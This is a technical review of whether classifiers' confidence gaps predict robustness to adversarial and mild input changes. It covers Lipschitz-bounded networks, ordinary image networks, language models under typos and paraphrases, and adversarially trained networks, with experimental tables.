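| Without weight scaling | 99.4% | 68.3 | 0% |

Among the four networks with a bound, the full L2NNN has both the largest average gap and the highest robust accuracy. But the average gap predicts robustness only roughly, even among these networks. The max-pooling network has a much smaller average gap than the network without the third loss term, and its robust accuracy is no lower.

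### Without a bound, any gap and any fragility

The network without weight scaling had huge gaps but no robustness. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove that a large gap does not rule this out. For any positive numbers τ, ε and C, there is a two-class classifier and an image x₀ with a gap above τ, a cross-entropy loss below ε and a local Lipschitz constant above C. The local Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate of change between any two points in a small ball around the image.

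The proof constructs such a classifier from two logits:

f₁(z) = A − n⟨z − x₀, u⟩  and  f₂(z) = 0

Here u is a direction in pixel space, and ⟨z − x₀, u⟩ is the distance that z has moved from x₀ in that direction. At x₀ the gap is A and the loss is log(1 + e^(−A)), so a large A makes the prediction look as safe as we like. Moving a distance t along u reduces the gap to A − nt, so the two logits tie at t = A/n. With A = 10 and n = 10,000, the softmax confidence is 99.995%, but a perturbation with L2 norm just over 0.001 flips the prediction.

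The theorem guarantees only a steep slope, which isn't enough to make a classifier fragile. With A = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, the slope is just as steep, but the boundary is 100 units away, and no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than √3,072, or about 55, units apart. Fragility follows because we can choose A and n independently. To put the boundary at a distance δ from an image with gap A, we set n = A/δ.

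The theorem shows that the size of a gap means nothing without knowing the slope, but it also doesn't show that the ranking within one network fails. The classifier is linear, so the gap at every point is exactly n times the distance to the boundary, and sorting images by gap would sort them perfectly by input margin. For the ranking to fail, the slope has to vary from image to image, as it did in the earlier example with slopes of 30 and 2.

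Trained networks can be very steep too. Brau and colleagues plot the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for ResNet-56, an ordinary network. It falls from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. A 1-Lipschitz network has a gap of only about 0.33 at the same image, but its certified radius is about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56 fails.

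A Lipschitz bound does not by itself make a network robust. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing all the logits of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz. Like any rescaling of the logits, this doesn't change the input margins or the ranking of inputs by gap. It only puts the gap in units of pixel distance. In the linear example, dividing by 10,000 turns the gap of 10 into 0.001, which is the true distance to the boundary.

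The benefit comes from training under the bound, because a network whose logits can't be steep can widen its gaps only by moving its boundary away from the images. A loss that rewards large gaps then also rewards robustness. The bound doesn't restrict the shape of the boundary. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 after randomising the labels. They attribute such networks' reputation for poor accuracy partly to the loss. Multiplying the logits by a larger constant inside the loss shifts the balance from robustness towards accuracy, and with a suitable constant a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

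Asante and colleagues used their theorem to argue that adversarial training should concentrate on images where the logits change quickly, instead of choosing them by gap. They attacked only 20% of the images in each training batch. On CIFAR-10, choosing those images by gap gave a robust accuracy of 31.92%, no better than the 31.95% from choosing at random. Choosing images whose logits changed most under alterations such as flipping and cropping, relative to the size of the alteration, gave 38.49%. This suggests the slope carries information that the gap lacks. But the evidence is indirect, because it shows which images are useful for training, and because a flipped image can be far from the original in pixel space.

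### How much of the robustness does the proof explain?

Qian and Wegman's networks guarantee a radius of g/2, so we can compare the guarantee with the attacks that the networks faced.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| Guaranteed L2 radius at the average gap | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| L2 limit of the attack | 3 | 1.5 |
| Gap needed to guarantee survival | 6 | 3 |
| Accuracy under the longest attack | 20.1% | 10.1% |

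An image would need a confidence gap more than twice the average on MNIST, and nearly nine times the average on CIFAR-10, for the proof to cover the attack.

In the MNIST bins, the observed robustness exceeds what the proof guarantees. In bin 1, 95% of the images survived and 50 failed. At least some of those failures were almost certainly successful attacks, because the network misclassifies only 1.3% of clean images and such mistakes tend to have small gaps. An attack of size 3 can succeed only where the gap is 6 or less, so the smallest gap in bin 1 is at most 6. No gap in bin 2 is larger than that, so no image in bin 2 has a guarantee beyond size 3. Yet 67% of the images in bin 2 survived.

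A weak attack could produce the same pattern, but running too few iterations doesn't seem to be the reason. Accuracy on MNIST was 20.3% after 1,000 iterations and stayed at 20.1% from 10,000 iterations to a million. All of these runs used the same attack algorithm, so a different one might still lower accuracy further.

Qian and Wegman's explanation is that the network is usually less steep near an image than the global bound allows. The global constant describes the steepest place anywhere in the space of images, while an attack on one image depends only on the slopes around it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned this idea into a theorem. For a predicted class c, they consider the difference f_c − f_j between its logit and that of each rival j. In the L2 case, the prediction can't change within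 the radius

α = max over R of min { R, min over j of [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / S_j(R) }

where S_j(R) is the steepest slope of f_c − f_j anywhere within a distance R of the image. The proof follows the lead of class c along the straight line from x to the altered image. The lead can't shrink faster than S_j(R) per unit of distance, so using it all up takes a distance of at least the lead divided by S_j(R). The guarantee can't exceed R, because the slope outside that ball is unknown. Choosing a larger ball raises this limit but may take in steeper places, which is why the formula looks for the best R.

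In a network whose logits are each 1-Lipschitz, the difference between two logits can have a slope of up to 2, so an MNIST image with a gap of 2.8 has a guarantee of 1.4. But if the slope of the difference never exceeds 0.9 within a distance of 3, closing the gap would take at least 2.8/0.9 = 3.1 units, and the guarantee rises to 3, the limit of the region where the bound holds. The slope can be this low because two logits often rise and fall together, leaving their difference almost unchanged. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. For linear classifiers, their theorem gives the exact distance to the boundary. The theorem requires a differentiable classifier, which excludes ReLU networks, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the guarantee to them.

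Qian and Wegman tested the explanation with a second MNIST network, which combined the L2NNN design with adversarial training. They measured the L2 norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of all ten logits with respect to all the pixels, at 1,000 test images. The norm averaged 1.05 for the original network and 0.83 for the adversarially trained one, and accuracy under the longest attack rose from 20.1% to 24.4%. They describe these results as consistent with their hypothesis but not proof of it.

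These averages also leave much unexplained. A Jacobian norm of 1.05 limits the slope of the difference between two logits to √2 × 1.05, or about 1.5. If that slope held all the way to the boundary, a gap of 2.8 would close after about 1.9 units, which is further than the guaranteed 1.4 but well short of 3. The true slope may be lower than this limit, and it may change along the way. Measuring the Jacobian only at the original images can't show whether either is true.

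### Why a bound does not fix the ranking

The accuracy-by-bin test depends on the order of the gaps, and a Lipschitz bound doesn't determine that order. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that the bound only limits how large each gap can be. Suppose the gap can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. An image with an input margin of 1 can then have any gap up to 1, and an image with a margin of 2 any gap up to 2. The first image could have a gap of 0.9 and the second a gap of 0.5, so the image with the smaller margin would have the larger gap.

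A simple function shows that this can happen. Suppose an image is a single number x, with the decision boundary at x = 0. The gap rises steadily from 0 at the boundary to 0.9 at x = 1, then falls to 0.5 at x = 2. The slope is never steeper than 1. The point at x = 2 is twice as far from the boundary as the point at x = 1, but its gap is only a little more than half as large.

Under the bound, a fragile image can't have a large gap, so a sufficiently large gap proves robustness. A small gap is inconclusive, because robust images can have one too. The bound shows which of two images is more robust only if the guaranteed radius of one exceeds the known margin of the other. For example, an L2NNN image with a gap of 2.8 must be further from the boundary than an image that an attack has flipped with a change of size 1. Most pairs of images are not separated this clearly.

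Some 1-Lipschitz functions do rank images perfectly. One is the signed distance function, which gives each image its distance to the decision boundary, with a positive sign for one class and a negative sign for the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof that it is 1-Lipschitz. If x and y belong to the same class, a path from x to the other class can go through y, so x's distance to the boundary is at most y's distance plus the distance between x and y. The same holds with x and y swapped. If x and y belong to different classes, the line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the length of the line.

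If a two-class network's confidence gap equalled the input's distance to the decision boundary, the certified radius would be the exact input margin. Béthune and colleagues show that among all classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, the signed distance function of the best boundary gives the largest guarantees. Nobody can write this function down because the best boundary is unknown. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to approximate it. Their design uses the fact that a smooth score whose slope is exactly 1 around the boundary equals the signed distance near it. A Lipschitz bound of 1 only requires the slope to be at most 1.

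Training may not come close to this ideal. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* proves that a function could have much stronger guarantees than the networks of 2018 had. But those networks failed to fit such a function. Their guarantees were similarly weak on training and test images, and larger networks and longer training did little to help.

Ngnawé and colleagues propose a weaker condition under which the gap would still keep the order of the input margins. It concerns the feature extractor h, which consists of all the layers before the last linear one. They hypothesise that the order is preserved if h acts locally as an isometry up to scale, meaning that

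‖x − x′‖ = κ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

for nearby images x and x′, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary. The nearest boundary point in pixel space then corresponds to the nearest boundary point in feature space, and the input margin is κ times the distance between the features. If the last layer treats all pairs of classes evenly, that distance is in turn proportional to the confidence gap. The factor κ has to be the same for every image. If h shrank distances twice as much around one image as around another, the two could still change places in the ranking.

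A Lipschitz bound guarantees only half of this condition, because it limits stretching but allows any amount of shrinking. Two-sided ReLU, norm-pooling and the reward for large gaps all work against shrinking, which may partly explain why the L2NNN's gaps rank images better than the proof requires. The slopes don't have to be close to the maximum for the gaps to rank images well. If every image's gap fell at half the permitted rate on the way to the boundary, the guaranteed margins would be only half the true ones, but the ranking would be perfect.

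## Does confidence predict robustness in ordinary networks?

An ordinary network has no useful Lipschitz bound, so an image with a large confidence gap can still lie very close to the decision boundary. Only experiments can show whether this happens often enough to make the gap a poor predictor of which images are more robust. Qian and Wegman's test of an ordinary MNIST network can't show this, because the attack succeeded on every image. Later researchers either measured each image's input margin or replaced the attack with milder changes to the images.

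### Sorting images by input margin

Qin and colleagues reversed the binning test by grouping images by robustness. They attacked each clean test image to find the smallest L2 change that alters the prediction, and called the size of that change the image's input margin. They then sorted the images by margin, split them into ten equal groups, and measured each group's clean accuracy and average softmax confidence. They tested three ordinary networks, with clean accuracies of 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet.

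In all three networks, accuracy and confidence both rose with the margin. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, generally by more for images closer to the boundary, and the two nearly matched for the most robust images. On ImageNet, however, the least robust tenth of images was fairly well calibrated, perhaps because a larger training set leads to less overfitting. When Qin and colleagues trained the same network several times, the predicted probabilities varied most for images near the boundary.

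So confidence and input margin are linked in ordinary networks, at least on average. But group averages can hide many exceptions. Suppose that, of the 1,000 least robust images, 600 have a confidence of 0.99 and 400 have a confidence of 0.60. Their average confidence is 0.83, which may be well below that of the robust groups, yet a ranking by confidence would mix the 600 fragile images in with the robust ones. The over-confidence near the boundary suggests that ordinary networks have many fragile images with high confidence.

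Confidence can also stop predicting robustness when it saturates. An ordinary network can fit its training data so closely that its confidence is near 100% on every training image. Qin and colleagues therefore had to sort the training images by how easy they were to attack. They trained networks with softer target labels for the easily attacked images, which improved calibration.

### Why images with small gaps flip

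Kalita and Singh tested mild, non-adversarial changes. They made six altered versions of each image by rotating it two degrees, raising its brightness or its contrast by 10%, adding faint noise, blurring it slightly, or re-saving it as a JPEG. They then counted how many versions kept the original label. Their 201 evaluations covered convolutional networks, vision transformers and small ensembles, on three collections of photographs and one of retinal scans.

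Their analysis relies on the inequality described earlier, that a change can flip a prediction only if √2 times the L2 size of the logit shift is at least as large as the gap. The proof is the same as for a 1-Lipschitz vector of logits, except that it uses the measured logit shift instead of the distance between the images, so it needs no Lipschitz constant. For example, if an image has a gap of 14.4, the median in Ullah and Khojasteh's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its prediction can flip only if the logits shift by at least 10.2.

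A flip therefore depends on both the gap and the size of the logit shift. The gap would predict flips badly if images with larger gaps also had larger shifts, which is the problem of uneven slopes again. For mild changes, the size of the shift varied between images but was almost unrelated to the gap (the rank correlation was −0.02 in the convolutional networks), so most flips fell on images with small gaps.

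The direct rank correlation between the gap and the number of versions that kept their label was 0.55 on average, and ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. Ties limit how high this correlation can be. In the convolutional networks, the six changes flipped only 5.4% of predictions on average, so most images kept their label every time and tied for the top rank. If 80% of the images never flipped and the other 20% all flipped equally often, even a perfect ranking by gap would give a correlation of only 0.69.

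Confidence is still an unreliable way to compare robustness between networks. Kalita and Singh took a network's features and trained a new last layer on them for only 50 steps. Its softmax confidence averaged 25.5%, but it was right on 79.3% of the images and kept its label on 90.9% of the altered versions. A fully trained layer on the same features averaged 96.3% confidence but kept its label only slightly more often, on 94.3% of the altered versions.

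### What a stability check adds to the gap

Kalita and Singh tested whether a prediction's sensitivity to small image changes, such as a two-degree rotation, reveals mistakes that the gap misses. They sorted the images of 84 runs into ten bins by gap. Within each bin that had at least five right and five wrong predictions, they tested whether the wrong predictions had larger logit shifts. At a given gap, the logits moved about as far for right predictions as for wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, and it exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs, which is what chance would produce.

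This explains why the gap separated right from wrong predictions on clean images much better than the stability check did. The table gives the AUROC of each score by model family. "Frozen" networks keep their ImageNet features, and only their last layer is trained on the new task.

| Model family | Confidence gap | Softmax confidence | Share of altered versions that kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|
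| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.874 | 0.876 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.920 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen frozen networks of varied design | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.704 |

The stability check did worst on predictions with a softmax confidence of at least 0.90, where a user would most want help. These included about 15 mistakes per run, and the check's AUROC on them was 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the gap. A combined score that also counted changes in confidence did better than the simple share, but on average it was still worse than softmax confidence in every family. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

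Averaging the softmax confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image was more useful than counting how many copies changed the predicted label. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the average reached an AUROC of 0.939. It keeps information from each copy's probabilities that a count of label changes discards.

### A guarantee from unlabelled images

Kalita and Singh also turned the inequality into a rule for accepting predictions that are unlikely to flip under the six mild changes. At a 5% error level, it works as follows:

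1. Take 1,000 unlabelled images, apply all six changes to each, and record √2 times the largest logit shift.
2. Sort these 1,000 numbers and use the 951st smallest as the threshold.
3. Accept the prediction for a new image if its gap exceeds the threshold.

The proof takes two steps. If an accepted image flips, the inequality implies that √2 times its largest logit shift is at least its gap, which is above the threshold. But if the new image comes from the same source as the other 1,000, the probability that this product exceeds the threshold is at most 5%.

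Across the 84 runs, the rule accepted 23.2% of the images. The networks classified 98.9% of these correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. Of all images, 0.02% were both accepted and flipped, or roughly one in a thousand of those accepted. The rule is cautious because it assumes the whole logit shift goes into closing the gap, which rarely happens.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits the number of accepted images that flip as a share of all images, not as a share of accepted images. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule accepted only 1.2% of the images, so the 5% guarantee would have held even if all of them had flipped. With transformers on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, it accepted 63.5%. Unlike a certified radius, the rule also covers only the six changes used to set the threshold.

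### Attacks and noise

Attacked images tend to have higher softmax confidence than clean ones, as the AUROC of 0.37 mentioned earlier shows. Kalita and Singh got that figure by attacking 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD, and larger attack limits lowered it further.

| L-infinity limit | AUROC of softmax confidence | AUROC of the combined stability score |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.829 |
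| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.800 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.726 |

At the largest limit, a randomly chosen attacked image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. PGD keeps raising the loss after the image crosses the decision boundary, which pushes the image deep into the region of a wrong class. Predictions were less stable on attacked images than on clean ones, so the stability score could detect the attacked images.

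An attacker who knows about the stability check can avoid it, but the attack then succeeds less often. Kalita and Singh gave the attack a second aim, to keep the new prediction stable under the six changes. With enough weight on that aim, the stability score's AUROC fell to 0.09 at a limit of 4/255, but the share of attacks that changed the prediction fell from 98% to 6%. They tried only one way of combining the two aims, and a better one might achieve both.

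The binning test uses gaps measured before the attack, so these detection figures aren't direct evidence about it. But the 98% success rate means that at most 20% of the top bin could survive, even if the gap ranks the images perfectly. An ordinary network's largest gaps therefore offer little protection at a limit of 4/255.

Random noise also inflates confidence, though less severely. Kalita and Singh tested the same 14 networks on a standard set of 19 kinds of image corruption. On the four kinds of noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. The confidence gap still separated right from wrong predictions, but with an AUROC of only 0.753, compared with 0.921 on clean images. Checking whether a slight blur changed the prediction worked better, with an AUROC of 0.878. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that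 noise.

This advantage is hard to use in practice. Combining confidence with the stability measures raised AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combined model to labelled examples of the same noise, but by only 0.009 when they fitted it to clean images alone. On blurred images, stability was a slightly worse predictor than the confidence gap.

### Mistakes that survive mild changes

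On clean images, the confidence gap performed worst for the retinal scans, where its AUROC for the frozen convolutional networks was 0.773, compared with 0.950 on STL-10. Networks made many stable mistakes on these scans, partly because drusen was rare in the training data. Retraining one whole network did not remove the problem. Its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 74.2%, but it still kept its label on 87.7% of the altered scans.

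Kalita and Singh then corrected for the rarity directly. To each class's logit, they added the logarithm of the class's share of the test set divided by its share of the training set. This raised the drusen logit by ln(0.25/0.080), or about 1.14, and changed the healthy logit by ln(0.25/0.472), or about −0.64. A drusen scan that the network had labelled healthy could change to drusen if the healthy logit had led the drusen logit by less than about 1.8.

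Across all the retinal models, the correction raised the share of drusen scans that the networks recognised from 14% to 53%. It removed about 40% of the difference between consistency and accuracy, but only about 15% when the test-set shares had to be estimated from unlabelled scans.

They also deliberately produced stable mistakes by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training data. The network learned to favour other classes and recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, down from 77%. Its labels for these images still stayed the same under 82% of the mild changes, compared with 87% before.

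In ordinary image networks, the gap predicts well whether a prediction will hold under mild, undirected changes to the image. Those changes shift the logits by amounts that have little to do with the gap, so small gaps close first. An attack can close even a large gap with a tiny change to the image. Qin and colleagues' averages suggest that the gap still helps somewhat to predict worst-case robustness, but not reliably enough for any single image.

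### Language models

A language model acts as a classifier when it answers a multiple-choice question. It gives each answer a probability, and the difference between the top two plays much the same role as the confidence gap. Rewording a question has no natural size comparable to an L2 distance, so researchers count how often typos, paraphrases and similar edits change the answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, assume that a correct answer with a small lead is fragile. They measure the lead of the correct option's score over that of the highest-scoring wrong option, and set a cutoff at the 25th percentile of the leads on altered validation questions. During fine-tuning, they penalise the model for giving probability to wrong options on questions with leads below or near this cutoff, especially when the probability repeatedly goes to the same wrong options.

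Li and colleagues tried the penalty on three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and altered the questions with typos, distracting text and new formatting. Accuracy on the model's worst answer option rose in 16 of 18 comparisons, although many of the gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. On CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the penalty barely changed accuracy under an L-infinity attack of 1/255. On a collection of textures, for instance, accuracy was 22.7% without the penalty and 22.3% to 22.7% with it, depending on where they applied it. They didn't measure how well a small lead predicts a flip.

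Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, using what amounts to a binning test. They gave six open-weight models 3,360 French multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with keyboard typos, missing accents or missing apostrophes. For each model, they sorted the questions it had originally answered correctly by the difference between its top two probabilities, then split them into quarters. The table shows the results for the heavier edits, which altered about 5% of the words for apostrophes and 10% for the other two. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

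| Model | Correct answers lost | Share of losses in the lowest quarter | Loss rate in the lowest quarter | Loss rate in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 115 | 86.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90 | 83.3% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79 | 93.7% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 178 | 63.5% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 116 | 85.3% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90 | 86.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

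If the probabilities were unrelated to stability, the lowest quarter would hold about 25% of the losses. This ranking did not require good calibration. Gemma-3-12B had an expected calibration error of 0.164 on the original questions, compared with 0.065 for Qwen3-14B, but its losses were just as concentrated. Yu and colleagues pooled seven tasks, from reading comprehension to mathematics, so some of the pattern may come from differences between tasks, if the harder ones have both smaller leads and more flips.

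There is less evidence on rewording. *ProSA* (2024) tested three models on questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, using 12 prompt templates. Each model was most confident on the questions where the choice of template mattered least. Like Qin and colleagues' experiment, this one grouped the questions by stability and averaged the confidence in each group, so it doesn't show how many confident answers were fragile.

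Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, found a much weaker link. They asked MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, whether a patient's chart supported a clinician's instruction, and repeated the task with three paraphrases of the prompt. When the answer never changed, the difference between the top two probabilities was mostly close to 1. But the rank correlation between that difference and stability was only 0.204, which was not quite statistically significant with at most 100 examples (p = 0.056).

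Paraphrasing a prompt may be a different kind of change from misspelling a few words. A new prompt could push the model towards "yes" or "no" on every question at once, and by more than a typical lead. Liu and Chu (2026) provide some support for this in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, where they found that the prompt template usually affects the logits more than the question does. They also derived an upper bound on how much the next token's log-probability can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The bound is too high to guarantee that rewording the prompt won't change the answer, much as the Lipschitz bound of an ordinary image network is too high to give a useful radius.

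The question still matters for larger models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much performance as open-weight models when prompts had word-level edits or added context, though it handled padding fairly well. The gap is harder to test on commercial models because some services return only the answer, so Kolbeinsson and colleagues had to leave such models out of their probability analysis.

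A model's wording may offer a substitute. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' answers with counterarguments and found that answers with more hedging at the start were more likely to change. But a counterargument gives the model new text to consider, so changing an answer in response to one is different from changing it because of a typo.

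## Does adversarial training produce the same link without a guarantee?

An adversarially trained network has no useful Lipschitz bound, so its confidence gap doesn't guarantee that any single image is robust. But training on attacked images pushes the decision boundary away from them, and it may also make the network's slopes more even across images. The gap could then still rank images by robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 robust networks, and the gap ranked images well in 30 of them.

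### Margin consistency

They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two images x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

where d_in is the input margin and d_out is the confidence gap. Their theorem links this property to a practical task, which is to pick out the images that an attack of limited size could flip. If a network is margin-consistent, then for every attack limit ε there is a cutoff λ such that the images with a gap of at most λ are exactly those with an input margin of at most ε. Conversely, if such a cutoff exists for every limit, the network is margin-consistent.

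To prove the first part, take all the images in a sample with a margin of at most ε, find the one with the largest margin, and use its gap as λ. Because the two orders match, every other image falls on the same side of both cutoffs. For the converse, suppose two images are in the wrong order. Image A has a margin of 0.5 and a gap of 2, while image B has a margin of 0.3 and a gap of 3. At a limit of 0.4, B is fragile and A is robust, but any cutoff high enough to flag B also flags A. (Strictly, the converse ignores ties. Two images with equal margins and different gaps violate the definition, but no attack limit ever separates them.)

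The theorem requires a good cutoff at every limit. A user who cares about only one limit just needs the fragile images to have smaller gaps than the robust ones. The order within each group doesn't matter, so a network can be good at detecting fragile images even if many pairs of images are out of order.

### Thirty networks with a strong link

Ngnawé and colleagues took most of their networks from RobustBench and trained five themselves. Nineteen classify CIFAR-10 images and 13 classify CIFAR-100. To estimate input margins, they ran FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, on all 10,000 test images without limiting how much it could change each image.

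They checked these estimates against AutoAttack. The share of images classified correctly with an estimated margin above 8/255 should match the robust accuracy at that limit. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so the check isn't fully independent, but the other three attacks would probably have exposed large errors at that distance.

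In the detection test, an image counts as fragile if its estimated margin is at most 8/255, whether or not the prediction is right. The binning test automatically counts mistakes on clean images as failures, but this test doesn't. The table shows the two weakest results and a selection of the others. The "false alarms" column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged at the lowest cutoff that catches 95% of the fragile ones.

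| Network | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 41.4% |
| DyART, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Lowest correlation among the other 30 | 0.68 | 93.0% | 29.8% | 39.1% |
| Most robust network, CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 96.9% | 17.9% | 67.7% |
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
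| Least robust network, CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 96.6% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Highest correlation, CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% | 28.9% |

A correlation of 0.75 means about 87.5% of pairs are in the right order. Among the 30 consistent networks, only one had an AUROC below 94%. The correlation didn't depend on robust accuracy, as the most and least robust networks in the table illustrate, so a network can rank its images well even when an attack changes its predictions for most of them.

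The results also hold beyond the main test. Correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 attacks, and from 0.63 to 0.78 across five ImageNet networks tested on 1,000 images each.

On CIFAR-10, the cutoff needed to catch 95% of the fragile images ranged from a gap of 1.2 in one network to 11.0 in another. A gap of 5 would suggest that an image is robust in the first network but not in the second, so each network needs its own cutoff.

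To investigate why the link holds, Ngnawé and colleagues measured how far each image's features moved when FAB pushed the image to the boundary. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the confidence gap, which fits their hypothesis that the feature extractor roughly preserves distances on the way to the boundary.

But they included no ordinary networks for comparison, so the experiment shows that the link is strong in robust networks, not how much of it adversarial training creates. They argue that input margins may not be meaningful when an attack can flip every image. That is true for detecting fragile images at 8/255, because there would be no robust images to separate them from. An ordinary network's margins still differ from image to image, though, and Qin and colleagues were able to sort images by them.

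### The two exceptions

Both inconsistent networks were trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins. MMA, from 2020, does this through adversarial training. DyART, which Xu, Sun and colleagues proposed in 2023, concentrates on the images with the smallest margins.

Enlarging margins directly doesn't always weaken the correlation with the gap. A version of the MMA network trained for L2 robustness had a correlation of 0.66 and an AUROC of 95.9%. Uneven spacing between the classes in the last layer isn't the main reason for the low correlations. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the gap with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, the correlations rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45.

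Measurement error may explain part of DyART's weak result. DyART uses FAB during training to find the nearest boundary point (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025, *Does simple trump complex?*), and Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB again to estimate the finished network's margins. Training with FAB may make the network unusually hard for FAB to search, which would make those estimates less accurate. This is only a possibility, and it wouldn't explain the even weaker result for MMA.

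The classifier's features contained much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict each image's input margin from those features. They used 5,000 training images, 1,000 of them for validation. They call the network's output a pseudo-margin.

| Network | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
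| MMA | Confidence gap | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| MMA | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| DyART | Confidence gap | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| DyART | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

The pseudo-margin made both networks much better at detecting fragile images, though neither matched the best of the other 30. Training it also requires first attacking thousands of images, whereas the confidence gap is available immediately.

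### Limits of the result

Ngnawé and colleagues warn that very long training might destroy margin consistency. When a network trains long after it classifies every training image correctly, the features of images in the same class tend to converge on a single point, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, every image in a class would have the same gap, regardless of its distance from the boundary. In practice some spread remains, and the researchers suggest that it contains the information about the margin.

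They also studied only natural test images, and left for later work images from other sources and images crafted to defeat the method. The altered images that FAB produced had very small gaps, below the detection cutoff in every network. But FAB is designed to find images at the boundary, where the gap is zero, and an attacker who continues past it can produce a larger gap.

The size of the confidence gap after a successful attack depends on how steeply the classifier's scores change with its input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) points out that an attack with a limited budget can't go far past the decision boundary if the classifier has a Lipschitz bound. Suppose one class's lead over another can change by at most 2 per unit of L2 distance. If an image has a gap of 0.4, an attack of size 0.5 can change that lead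 by at most 1, so the new winner's gap is at most 0.6. An adversarially trained network may behave this way around most images, but without a bound nobody can rule out exceptions.

### Why adversarial training did worse in a 2018 test

Qian and Wegman also ran their binning test on adversarially trained networks, and found that the confidence gap tracked robustness less well there than in their own L2NNNs. The adversarially trained networks came from Madry and colleagues, whose method is the standard form of adversarial training. But in a network that Ngnawé and colleagues trained with the same method, the gap and robustness had a correlation of 0.75.

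The most important difference is probably the norm. Madry and colleagues trained their networks against L-infinity attacks, but Qian and Wegman attacked them with changes limited in L2. Qian and Wegman used these networks because the only published ones trained against L2 attacks were reportedly less robust, even to L2 attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues always measured margins in the same norm as the training attacks.

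A network's gaps can rank images by margin well in one norm and badly in the other. If the gap's slope with respect to each pixel value stays constant on the way to the boundary, the L-infinity margin is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute slopes, and the L2 margin is the gap divided by the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. For example, two images might both have a gap of 1, but the first has a slope of 0.1 for each of 100 pixel values and the second has a slope of 10 for a single pixel value, with all other slopes zero. Both have an L-infinity margin of 0.1, but the L2 margin is 1 for the first image and 0.1 for the second. Training against L-infinity attacks doesn't directly push the network to remove such differences.

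The datasets and attacks differed too. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test MNIST. On that dataset, the adversarially trained network kept only 7.6% accuracy after Qian and Wegman's longest attack, so accuracy in the top bin can't exceed 76%. Qian and Wegman explain that near-zero gradients slowed their attack on this network, so results from a shorter attack would partly reflect where the search got stuck. On CIFAR-10, their L2 limit of 1.5 was three times the limit in Ngnawé and colleagues' L2 tests. But the L2NNN's overall accuracy under that attack was almost as low as the adversarially trained network's, so low accuracy alone can't explain the difference on CIFAR-10.

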